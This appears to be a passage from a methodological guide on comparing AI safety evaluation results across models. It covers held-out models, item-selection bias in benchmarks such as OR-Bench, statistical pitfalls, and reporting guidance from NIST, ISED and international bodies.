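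A paper can avoid most of this dispute by giving both intervals and saying what each one covers.

### Results that hold in every model

The choice of models matters much less when they all show the same result. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on records of agents using tools. Each record stops at a risky moment, and the model writes the agent's next thought and action. Some scenarios come in two versions. In one, the agent has a safe way to do what the user asked. In the other, doing that would cause the harm, so the agent has to warn, refuse or suggest something else.

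All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to comply:

| Group | Unsafe with a safe path | Unsafe without one |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4 to 7.4% | 26.8 to 40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0 to 21.5% | 57.9 to 82.6% |

These ranges show that every frontier model's rate rose by at least 19.4 points (26.8 − 7.4), so the group's average rise is at least that large however the models are weighted. For the open-weight models, the minimum is 36.4 points. In *SayDo*, some weightings would show no average rise, because two of the six models became slightly safer.

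If the 20 models were independent, the chance of such agreement in a sign-flip test would be about 2 in a million. Even if family ties reduced them to eight independent groups, the chance would be 2 in 256, or less than 1%.

The design of the scenarios makes this agreement less surprising. When there is no safe path, carrying out the request is unsafe by definition, so a model that carried out every request would fail all of those scenarios and only some of the others. A rise in failures is therefore likely for any model that sometimes complies without assessing the risk. The size of the rise and the models' responses are more informative. Frontier models mostly suggested an alternative, while open-weight models more often went ahead. All the scenarios come from 157 original records, so the result could still be specific to that kind of scenario.

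An effect can also go in the same direction for every model but differ widely in size. In *History Anchors*, the sentence about consistency raised the unsafe rate of all 17 models, but by 3 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 98 for Sonnet 4.6. The data support the claim that the sentence made every tested model less safe, but not a single estimate of how much.

### Capability and safety, within and between families

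Claims that safety improves or worsens with capability usually rest on a correlation across models, and the models in the set can determine its sign. Suppose three developers each release a small and a large model:

| Developer | Small model: capability, unsafe rate | Large model: capability, unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30, 40% | 40, 45% |
| Q | 50, 25% | 60, 30% |
| R | 70, 10% | 80, 15% |

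Across all six models, more capable models tend to have lower unsafe rates (correlation −0.88), but every developer's large model is less safe than its small one. The overall correlation is negative because the developers with more capable models are also more careful, so it is not evidence that a developer would make its model safer by scaling it up.

A tester can separate the two patterns by subtracting each family's average from its models' scores before calculating the correlation. In this example, that gives a correlation within families of +1. A regression with a separate term for each developer also separates the patterns. Both methods need at least two models per family, so a comparison of flagships alone can't show what happens when a developer makes its own model more capable.

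In real families, small models aren't consistently safer or less safe than large ones. The small GPT models did far better than the large ones in *History Anchors* with the consistency prompt, but GPT-5.4 Mini did far worse than GPT-5.5 on the plainly malicious requests from Weidener and colleagues. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 45.3% of those requests, less than half the rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

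The developer can easily affect refusal rates more than model size does. Mistral Large 3 refused 1.3% of the malicious requests, far fewer than Google's small model. A set with many Mistral and Amazon models could therefore give quite a different correlation between capability and refusal than a set with many Anthropic and Google models.

Correlations across a few models also depend heavily on which models are included. *SayDo* concludes that safety tests in text don't predict how the same models behave when they control robots. Across its six models, the correlation between the unsafe rates in chat and in the simulator is 0.45, but it falls to 0.05 without Qwen, the least safe model in both settings. The conclusion holds clearly for DeepSeek and Kimi, but not for the three closed-weight models, whose rates barely changed between chat and the simulator. Six models are too few to say how well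 chat results predict robot control in general.

### Choosing the models to compare against

A claim such as "ten times as likely to act unsafely" depends on the comparison model as much as on the model under test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 80% of *SayDo*'s simulator episodes. This rate is 80 times that of GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.5 times that of Claude Fable 5.2 and about 10 times the pooled rate of the three closed-weight models, but it is the same as Kimi's and slightly below Qwen's. A ratio to GPT-6 Astra can't be calculated because that model had no unsafe episodes.

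The odds ratio of 21 for Anthropic's models has the same weakness, because the comparison group combines models that almost never refuse with one that nearly always does. Comparing Anthropic's models with one model at a time gives accurate results that would support very different conclusions. A rough calculation from average refusal rates, without the adjustments for task and risk, puts their odds of refusing at 44 times those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, twice those of GPT-5.5 and a fifth of those of Kimi K2.6.

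The choice of models matters most when the result may affect policy. If a government agency compares a foreign model with only the best-protected domestic flagships, the foreign model will look worse than it would against the full range on sale. If the foreign model has open weights and the domestic ones don't, the comparison also can't separate the effect of country from the effect of openness, as in *SayDo*. Adding a domestic open-weight model of similar capability would help separate them.

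Which models to compare also depends on what the user would otherwise choose. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers can't replace DeepSeek with GPT-6 Astra, a closed-weight flagship, so the useful comparison is with other open-weight models. For a company willing to use either through an API, GPT-6 Astra is a fair alternative. The tester should name the comparison models and the reason for choosing them before seeing any results, then publish the rate for each model so that readers can calculate the ratio that fits their decision.

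## Testing the finding on held-out models

Leaving a model out of an average shows how much the average depends on that model, but it doesn't undo any influence the model had on the test. If a tester wrote the items while watching one model fail, that model will score badly on them however the average is calculated. A fairer check is to run the finished test on held-out models, which played no part in making it or in forming the hypothesis.

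### How a model can shape its own test

The models used to develop a test influence it most directly through the choice of items. Test makers often try candidate items on a few models and keep the ones that produce failures, so those models are later tested on items selected for their own failures.

A scoring method can also work better on some models than on others. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a test of over-refusal, counted refusals on its largest prompt set by searching for phrases that models of the time commonly used, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". On a sample of replies, the phrase search and a GPT-4 judge gave almost the same refusal rate for Claude-3-opus (88.0% and 88.2%), but for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo the search gave 34.7% and the judge 40.2%. The search could miss more refusals from a newer model that words them differently. Similarly, a system prompt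 that a tester has adjusted until it has the desired effect on one model may have much less effect on others.

The third influence is on the choice of hypothesis. In *SayDo*, the 1 in 20 chance that the three open-weight models would have the three largest rises holds only if somebody chose that split in advance. Somebody who sees the results first can try many other splits, such as by country, price or release date. With five unrelated ways to split six models into two groups of three, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The natural way to test a pattern noticed in old models is to check whether it holds in new ones.

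### Why fresh runs are not always enough

Suppose two models, A and B, are each unsafe 10% of the time on every one of 1,000 items, independently. A tester runs A once and keeps the 100 items on which it was unsafe. The expected rates on those items are:

| Run | Unsafe rate on the kept items |
|---|---|
| A, in the run used for selection | 100% |
| A, in a fresh run | 10% |
| B | 10% |

A's 100% is pure luck. The kept items are no harder for A than the discarded ones, so a fresh run removes the bias completely.

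Now suppose that A is always unsafe on the same 100 items and never on the other 900. B is also always unsafe on 100 items and never on the rest, but only about ten of its 100 are also in A's. If the items are selected with A, a fresh run of A is still unsafe on 100% of them, and B on about 10%. Selecting with B would reverse the two numbers. The models are equally safe on the full list, but repeated runs on only the selected items would not show this.

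Real models fall between these extremes. Let p be the unsafe rate that both models have on the full list, ρ the correlation between two runs of A on the same item, and r the correlation between a run of A and a run of B on the same item. The expected rates on the kept items are then:

- A in a fresh run: p + ρ(1 − p)
- B: p + r(1 − p)

The unfair gap between them is (ρ − r)(1 − p). The median ρ in *V3AST-Bench*, the test of coding agents described earlier, was 0.74. With p at 10%, a fresh run of A would be unsafe on 77% of the kept items. If r is 0.3, B would be unsafe on 37%, so A would look 40 points worse than B even though the two are equally safe. If B is a sibling with similar weaknesses and r is 0.6, its rate would be 64% and the gap only 13 points. The selection inflates the sibling's rate too, even though nobody used the sibling to choose the items.

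This matters when somebody ranks A and B together, but not to a developer who wants to find and fix A's weaknesses.

### Benchmarks that chose items with named models

*OR-Bench* has 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky, and a hard subset of about 1,000. Cui and colleagues drew the subset from prompts that at least three large models had refused. They name six such models, including Claude-3-opus and Llama-2-70b, and then score the same models on the subset alongside the others. Some of the refusal rates:

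| Model | Helped select? | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-opus | yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | no | 20.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | no | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-2-70b | yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-13b | no | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama-2-7b | no | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3-70b | yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | no | 6.8% | 69.3% |

Claude-3-opus refused about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 on the full set, but far more often on the hard subset. Llama-2-70b went from the lowest refusal rate in its family to the highest. The phrase search scored the full set and GPT-4 scored the hard subset, but the two methods agree too closely on Claude-3-opus for the change of scorer to explain the 82-point rise in its refusal rate.

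The selection method partly guarantees high refusal rates for the models used to choose the prompts. If the six named models were the whole panel, at least three of them refused each prompt in the subset, so their average refusal rate had to be at least 50%, and it is 62%. Selection doesn't distort every comparison, though. Llama-3-70b still refused much less than Llama-3-8b, even though only the larger model helped to choose the prompts. Some of the rise also comes from the prompts themselves, since a prompt that three models refuse is probably more provocative than most.

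Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset amplifies refusal rates, and they recommend the full set as a guide to ordinary use. They also suggest that the selection may explain the Llama-2 result, but their main table doesn't mark which models were used to select the prompts. The full set is therefore better for comparing how much models over-refuse.

Researchers were filtering tests against models before *OR-Bench*. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four tests of language understanding and removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer from one model's internal representation of the text. They repeated this with 18 models as the filter. The models' ranking changed with the filter. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was built on its own base model, and none rose.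 The scored copies had gone through separate training runs, so these were stable weaknesses that fresh runs don't remove.

Some test makers instead ask people to write questions that fool a particular model. One such dataset, ANLI, used the model RoBERTa-large in its second and third rounds. When Phang and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large without ANLI's data, it scored well below chance on those rounds, which is a strong sign that the questions targeted that model's particular errors.

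Selecting test questions by how certain models respond can also favour those models. For *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of medical ethics, the team kept a harmful question only if at least two of five named models refused it, which reduced 3,350 candidates to 1,935. The team then built longer conversations from these questions and mostly scored other versions from the same five families. Those families might therefore be expected to look safer than others.

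The team checked for this by comparing 15 models from the five families with three from outside, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. On a ten-point safety scale, Claude and GPT models averaged 8.8, the outside models 6.2, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models below 5.7. A test across the 18 models found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.30). But three outside models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the team's interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points in favour of the five families. The check also can't distinguish an unfair advantage from a real one, since Claude and GPT models may be safer. It would be better to rebuild the list for each family using only the other four models' refusals, and see whether that family's score falls.

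*BARC-Bench*, a newer example, tests office agents on tasks selected because GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed them. Its results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are informative, but ranking GPT-5.6 Sol against them on those tasks would be unfair.

### How large the bias is

Li measured the effect for tests that select items by how many models in a panel answer them correctly. MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, dropped questions that at least five of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a programming test, kept tasks that fewer than half of a panel could solve.

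If testers drop the items that enough models pass, a model's own vote can never raise its score, as long as testers score the same answers they counted as votes. Its vote decides whether an item stays only when the other votes leave that item exactly at the threshold. If the model fails the item, the item stays and counts against it, and if the model passes, the item is dropped and the model loses a success.

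Li estimated the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a model lost 4.07 points by being on the panel with eight voters and 0.39 points with 96. On the questions behind MMLU-Pro, it lost 6.48 points with eight voters and 1.03 with 64. A larger panel therefore reduces the penalty a lot, but a penalty of 4 to 6 points is bigger than many gaps between leading models.

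Li tested how much of the penalty was luck by letting models vote with their answers in one prompt format and scoring their answers in another. With eight voters, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24, and across a range of panel sizes about a third of it remained. That third reflects weaknesses that persist across formats. More of the penalty might remain if the models were scored on new answers in the original format, because those answers would also share that format's difficulties.

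The effect also extended to models from the same line that were not on the panel. When four of the eight panel members came from one line, the line's other models scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from elsewhere, than when only one member did. That penalty is small, but among the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed. In every pair, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, the line that had four of the eight votes. The votes may not be the only cause, because people also reviewed the questions after the models had voted.

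These are capability tests, so their effect sizes can't be assumed to hold for refusals or unsafe actions. The arithmetic of the vote still applies, except that selecting items for safe behaviour turns the penalty into a bonus.

### Which model to hold out

A held-out model can be a close relative of the original models or come from another company. The choice determines how much a result can show:

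| Held-out model | If the finding holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling of similar size | It isn't a quirk of one model, but may be specific to the developer | It may not hold even within the family |
| Another size tier of the same version | It doesn't depend on one size | Size, or something that changes with it, may matter |
| Later release in the same family | It survived one round of retraining | The developer may have fixed it, or changed something else |
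| Another developer's model | It isn't specific to one company's training or filters | It may be specific to the original family |

A sibling model is weak evidence about other families because it would often show the same effect even if the effect were specific to its own family. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be general or specific to one family, and a sibling would show it 90% of the time if it is general and 80% of the time if it is specific. Seeing it in the sibling then raises the probability that it is general from 50% to only 53% (0.45 ÷ 0.85). If the chances for a model from another family were 90% and 20%, seeing it there would raise the probability to 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55). Not seeing it there would lower the probability to 11%, compared with 33% for not seeing it in the sibling.

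The similarity between models in the same family varies. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that rates of refusal and harmful answers varied less within families than between them. Llama models refused often across generations, while Qwen models refused little. They suggest that one model gives a reasonable picture of its family for the generations they tested. But the comparison between families rests on a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful answers).

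Releases from the same family sometimes behave very differently. On the full *OR-Bench* set, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 34.7% of the harmless prompts, the June version 2.4% and the January 2024 version 0.9%. The first version's refusal rate would have been a very poor guide to the next version's. A later release can therefore be a demanding test of a finding even though it comes from the same family.

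The most useful held-out models are those for which rival explanations predict different results. For *SayDo*, testing an American open-weight model and a Chinese closed-weight one would help separate the effect of openness from that of country. If openness matters, the unsafe rate should rise in the American model and stay flat in the Chinese one. If something about the two countries' developers matters, the opposite should happen. Both explanations predict a flat rate for another closed American model, so testing one would not help distinguish them.

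Testing on one outside family is much better than testing on none, but it can't establish a general rule. If n randomly chosen families all show an effect, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 0.05^(1/n) of all families show it. This lower bound is 37% for three families, 55% for five and 74% for ten. In practice the families are never chosen at random, so even these bounds are optimistic.

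### Predicting a model that nobody has tested

Models' scores on different tests are related, so it may be possible to estimate a new model's score without running the whole test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly measuring capability. Less than a quarter of the table was filled, but in the parts with no missing scores, two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation.

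The BenchPress method first gives each model an overall level and each benchmark an overall difficulty. It then adds an adjustment based on two hidden factors, to account for differences such as a model being stronger at mathematics than its overall level suggests. To place a new model on these scales, BenchPress needs a few of that model's real scores, called seeds.

To imitate a real release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models using only models that had come out earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one seed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because they count the seeds as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 published scores and ten are seeds, a third of its errors are zero by definition, and the reported median is about the lower quartile of the errors on the other 20 scores.

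In 2024, Ruan and colleagues took a related approach called observational scaling laws. They summarised existing models' general capability from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and used the summary to predict particular abilities. This avoids training new models at different scales, but it assumes that the next model will follow the same relationship as earlier ones.

That assumption often fails at the frontier. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods estimate a model's full score from a fraction of the questions. All of them relied on similarity between the new model and the old ones, and did markedly worse on models stronger than those used for fitting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same problem. When its methods were fitted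 on weaker models and used to predict the scores of the top 30%, a plain random sample of questions beat every method except one that corrects its predictions using the new model's answers.

These methods learn which questions predict a model's overall score, but a model with different training may fail on different questions. The margin of error of a random sample doesn't depend on which questions the model fails. If a tester draws 100 of 1,000 questions at random and the model is unsafe on 20% of them, the margin of error for its unsafe rate on all 1,000 is about ±7 percentage points.

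Safety rates are probably harder to predict than capability scores. An error of 5 points matters little when scores run from 20 to 90%, but most models' harmful-action rates in *Lumen-bench* were below 3%. The relationships between safety measures also seem less stable. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 models. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and measures, and Cui and colleagues used the hard subset for the harmless prompts. But a predictor fitted to the earlier models to rate cautious models as safe would have misjudged many models in the later study.

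A prediction doesn't belong in a table of measured rates, but it can still help testers choose which models to test first. A large prediction error shows that the new model behaves differently from the old ones.

### Held-out items

A test can also hold out prompts, keeping them secret so that developers can't train on them. Training on a public benchmark's prompts, whether deliberately or by accident, can help a model do well on them without making it safer in general.

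In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, started a programme on this principle called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It runs models on sequestered data, which their developers can't see (NIST, 2026). Outside groups supply original datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, and to publish scores with measures of uncertainty.

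According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the program's initial tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't measure refusals or unsafe actions. The program began with three tests and results from one model. NIST has warned against assuming that early results predict performance elsewhere, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

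Secrecy doesn't make the items a fair sample. If a data provider had chosen them because one model failed them, that model would still be at a disadvantage. Nor does secrecy broaden the set of models, and because developers volunteer, the models in AITE may not be typical. A complete check varies both items and models:

| | Original items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | The first result | Does it hold for these models on similar items? |
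| Held-out models | Does it hold for other models on this test? | Does it hold for other models on similar items? |

New test items matter more for a later release than for an older model, because the later release may have been trained on the published test. A better score could then mean either that the developer improved the model or that its training data included the prompts. An older model from another family, released before the test was published, avoids this problem but may be out of date.

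### Running the test

A tester who wants to check a finding on held-out models can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the items, system prompt, judge and scoring rules, and save a dated copy.
2. Write down the hypothesis, including its direction, the smallest effect that would matter and the result that would count against it.
3. List every model that helped to write, select or score the items, and every model whose results suggested the hypothesis.
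4. Name the held-out models and their exact variants. Include at least two families that don't appear on the list.
5. Run the test once on each, with the planned number of runs per item, and publish the result whatever it is.
6. Report the original and held-out models separately, with a rate for each model.

Testing the held-out models once means running one planned test, which may include several runs of each item. The tester can repeat runs that time out if the plan allows it, but can't change the judge just because the held-out results look odd. If the judge is faulty, the tester should fix it, rescore every model and find new held-out models, because the old ones have influenced the scoring.

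Results on held-out models should be reported separately because effects often shrink on new models. Suppose an effect averages 30 points in the six original models and 12 points in four held-out ones. The average over all ten is about 23 points, which hides the drop. The 12-point average is the better estimate of the effect in other models, but it is imprecise because it comes from only four models, and the drop could partly reflect which models the tester chose.

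Sometimes models from every major developer have already been used to build the test. One remedy is to keep separate groups of models from the start, as *SSP-Bench* did. Li points to another, selecting items with models from half of the owners and scoring models from the other half. No model then influences the choice of items it is scored on, but related models from other owners may still have some of the same effect.

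## Reporting a comparison, and reading one

Readers can't tell from two percentages how a tester chose the variants, combined the runs or picked the models. If the report leaves these choices out, readers have to take the comparison on trust. A good report gives them enough information to repeat the comparison, and to change any choice they disagree with.

### What to report

| What to report | Error it exposes |
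|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, refusals and total runs for each model under each condition | An average that hides opposite results |
| Number of items, and runs per item | Ten runs of 100 items treated as 1,000 separate tests |
| The rule for combining runs, and how many items had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k unsafe runs | A rate over many attempts set beside a rate for one attempt |
| The judge's true and false positive rates on each model's replies, with the number of human labels | A gap that comes from the judge |
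| Runs lost, blocked, disputed or left out, by model | A low rate that comes from discarding awkward runs |
| Exact variant, access route and test dates | A filtered product compared with a bare model, or an old version passed off as the current one |
| Refusals of matched harmless requests | A low unsafe rate that comes from refusing nearly everything |
| Why the tester chose these models | A model that looks good only beside a hand-picked rival |
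| Weights in any average | One developer with many models dominating the result |
| The unit of replication (run, item, model or family) | A margin of error for new prompts read as one for new models |
| The result without each model, and without each family | A general claim that rests on one developer |
| Models that helped to make the test or suggested the hypothesis, and models held out | A model scored on items picked for its own failures |
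| Who ran the test and who paid for it | A developer grading its own model |

Much of this fits in one file with one row per run, listing the model, item number, run number, system prompt, verdict and any filter block. With that file, a reader can count the runs, combine them by another rule, reweight the average or drop a family. The file doesn't have to be big. *Lumen-bench*, with 30 models and 6,480 cases each, would need 194,400 rows.

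The tester also has to report the exact variants, the judge's accuracy, the reason for choosing the models and the models' part in making the test. Readers are least likely to notice if the last is missing. A careful reader can spot missing runs in a file, but can't tell that the team ran a pilot and threw away every item that one particular model handled safely.

### Rewriting a headline

In an invented example, a report states that "family A is three times safer than family B" after testing two models from each developer. Each model received 200 harmful requests five times each through the API, with no system prompt, and 100 harmless requests once each.

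| Model | Unsafe runs, of 1,000 | Items never unsafe | Unsafe once | Unsafe twice | Unsafe all five times | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagship | 60 | 165 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| A, small | 20 | 188 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
| B, flagship | 70 | 182 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| B, small | 170 | 152 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 5 |

A's models acted unsafely in 80 of 2,000 runs (4%) and B's in 240 of 2,000 (12%), so the headline's arithmetic is right. But "three times safer" is a poor description, because the same data give safe rates of 96% and 88%, and someone who prefers B could say that A is only 9% safer (96 ÷ 88 = 1.09). Reporting both unsafe rates avoids this dispute.

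Nearly all of the difference comes from the small models, at 2% and 17%. The flagships are at 6% and 7%.

To see how far these gaps might change with similar requests, take each item's average over its five runs as one observation. The 200 averages have a variance of about 0.121 for B's small model and 0.007 for A's, so the margin of error for the gap is 1.96 × √((0.121 + 0.007) ÷ 200), or 5 points. The gap between the small models is therefore 15 points, give or take 5. For the flagships, the same calculation gives 1 point, give or take 4. (Comparing the models item by item would probably narrow both margins, but the table doesn't show which items each model failed on.)

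The ranking of the two flagships reverses if the concern is repeated attempts. A's flagship acted unsafely at least once on 35 items and B's on 18, because B's failures are mostly on a few requests that it gets wrong every time. A's models also refused several times as many harmless requests, so part of the small model's advantage may come from refusing more requests overall.

A claim that the data support would be:

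> On 200 harmful requests, each tried five times through the API with no system prompt, A's small model acted unsafely in 2% of runs and B's in 17%. On similar requests, the gap between the small models would probably be 10 to 20 points. The flagships' unsafe rates, 6% for A and 7% for B, were too close to tell apart. A's models refused 24 to 31% of harmless requests and B's refused 5 to 6%.

This is much longer than the headline. If there is room for only one sentence, it should report that A's small model did far better than B's on this test and that the flagships did about equally well. Neither version justifies calling A the safer family.

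Even the claim about the small models assumes that the team didn't choose the requests because B fails on them, and that the judge was equally accurate on both models. The table doesn't show whether either is true.

### What current guidance covers

The most detailed official guidance in the United States is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. Its voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and are mainly meant for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The document was still a draft in July, when an international group of AI institutes linked to that version in its own guidance.

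The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers much of the checklist. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and has a section on qualifying claims. It names two sources of random variation, the model's own randomness and the choice of test items, but omits the choice of models.

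The Princeton researchers want the final version to make several runs per item a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that if an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but can't plan for failures that fall on different tasks each time. They base this on a study that ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task.

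They also ask evaluators to report how severe the failures are, which would be a good addition to the checklist. An unsafe-action rate counts a misplaced calendar entry and a deleted database as one failure each, so two agents with the same 5% rate could do very different amounts of damage. When the researchers went through transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

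Severity ratings require judgement, though. The Princeton team used a language model to assign them, so they need the same checks against human labels as any other verdict. An easy first step is to report irreversible unsafe actions separately.

The draft concentrates on capability, or what a model can do. The Box Commons, an organisation that wants independent credentials for AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft covers security and robustness but doesn't treat unsafe behaviour as a subject of its own. The comment also points out that the draft treats an evaluation as a single event and gives no advice on when to repeat it. This gap matters because developers replace models every few months and change the filters in between.

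### An international guide with a narrow scope

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which linked to the draft in July, is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It excludes refusal testing, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Almost every study of safety rates falls under at least one of these exclusions.

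Some of the network's advice still applies. It wants evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and the rule for combining runs. Recording the provider matters most for open-weight models, because companies that host the same model can run it differently. For example, one company may store the weights less precisely to save memory. Two testers could then get different rates from the same model without either making a mistake.

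The network says scoring should be identical for every model, but prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of. Different prompts can make a safety comparison unfair. A tester who tries 50 wordings on one model and five on another will probably find a worse failure in the first. Reports that use tailored prompts should therefore give the number of wordings tried on each model.

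The advice on automatic judges is to check their scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A comparison needs such a sample from each model, because a judge's error rates can differ between models.

The network also recommends splitting the items so that evaluators don't adjust their prompts on the same data they report. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five items for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final result. These shares would suit most safety tests poorly. With 100 items, only 20 to 30 would remain for the result, and a model with no failures on them could still have a true unsafe rate of 10% or more. Testers who don't tune anything can use every item for the result, but those who do should probably write extra items for tuning.

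These splits keep items apart, not models, so they are no substitute for held-out models.

### Canadian and European requirements

ISED, Canada's industry department, has published a shorter guide in the network's series, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It lists the minimum to report for any evaluation: its purpose, its method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Unlike the network's guide, it covers more than automated tests, and it warns that a judge model counting refusals can make systematic mistakes.

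ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74 to 89%, so a second model that gets 87 right may not really be better. That conclusion is right, but checking whether the intervals overlap isn't a reliable way to compare models that answered the same questions.

Suppose the second model got 90 right, with an interval of 83 to 94%, which still overlaps the first model's. If it got right all 83 questions that the first model did, plus seven more, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.016, which is good evidence of a real difference. If instead it got right 17 questions that the first model missed, and missed 10 that the first model got right, the scores would be the same but the evidence would be weak. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report gives results for each question.

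In the European Union, the relevant text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the network's guide, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result must be correct for the conditions tested and carry over to real use, and someone else must be able to obtain it again.

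Most of the checklist serves one of these three aims. Judge accuracy and exclusions affect internal validity, the choice of variants and items affects external validity, and settings and dates affect reproducibility. But a developer could presumably show all three to a regulator without publishing the underlying counts, so the requirement doesn't guarantee that outsiders can redo a comparison.

### What published results contain

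Actual reports fall far short of the guidance. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of evaluation results and checked what information came with them. The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, mostly for English-language tests.

To judge whether others could repeat a result, the team looked for only a few settings. For ordinary tests, these were the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agents, they also included the program that runs the agent and the evaluation's plan and limits. The team grouped the results by model, benchmark and type of score, and 96.5% of the 50,461 groups lacked at least one of these settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of groups, and every agent result lacked the evaluation plan and limits.

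For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an independent evaluator, and the developers' entries were less complete. On average, they had 0.0% of the basic settings filled in, compared with 16.6% for the independent evaluators' entries.

The benchmarks' documentation was just as thin. Reuel and colleagues scored each benchmark against a list of 28 fields, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limits, and the median score was 10.7%, equivalent to three of them. No entry had a link to a preregistration, a plan filed before the results came in, although the international network describes preregistration as best practice in its glossary.

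These figures probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplied most of the documentation, so the median benchmark had no description there. A blank can also mean that the database missed information that exists elsewhere, such as in the text of a paper. The figures are better evidence of what a reader can find in one place than of what evaluators wrote down.

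Independent checks are rare too, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. When several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and two honest evaluators can easily differ by that much on a short test. Still, these differences are a reason not to compare one organisation's score for model A with another's for model B, since a gap of a few points could come from the testers rather than the models.

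Safety benchmarks did better in that 0.8% of their results came only from the developer, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But the database relies heavily on public leaderboards and shared test software, so it may miss tests that a company runs privately and reports only in its own documents.

The database also makes it easier to see what a headline number refers to. In the paper's example, the 0.994 that GPT-5 is said to score on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as reported by one testing company. A "safety score" may also cover only one kind of harm in one language. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the database, advises policymakers to treat a company's safety score as a claim and not an audited fact.

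### Reading a developer's own table

Developers' system cards need the same care. In the September table described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%, a gap of 1.67 points. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on the number of requests, not on the two decimal places reported. With 500 independent requests per model, the margin of error for the gap would be about 2.6 points, too large to distinguish the two models. With 5,000, it would be about 0.8 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

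The next thing to check is which models are being compared. All five models in that table are Anthropic's, so it can show how Fable 5.1 compares with other Anthropic models but not whether Claude is safer than GPT or Gemini. Combining it with a table from OpenAI's card wouldn't help, since each company uses its own prompts, judge and definition of harm. To compare developers, somebody has to run the same test on all of their models.

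A reader should also look for notes on the variants used for each number and on changes to the test. These notes are easy to skip, but they can explain a difference of a point or two, which is often all that separates the models in the table.

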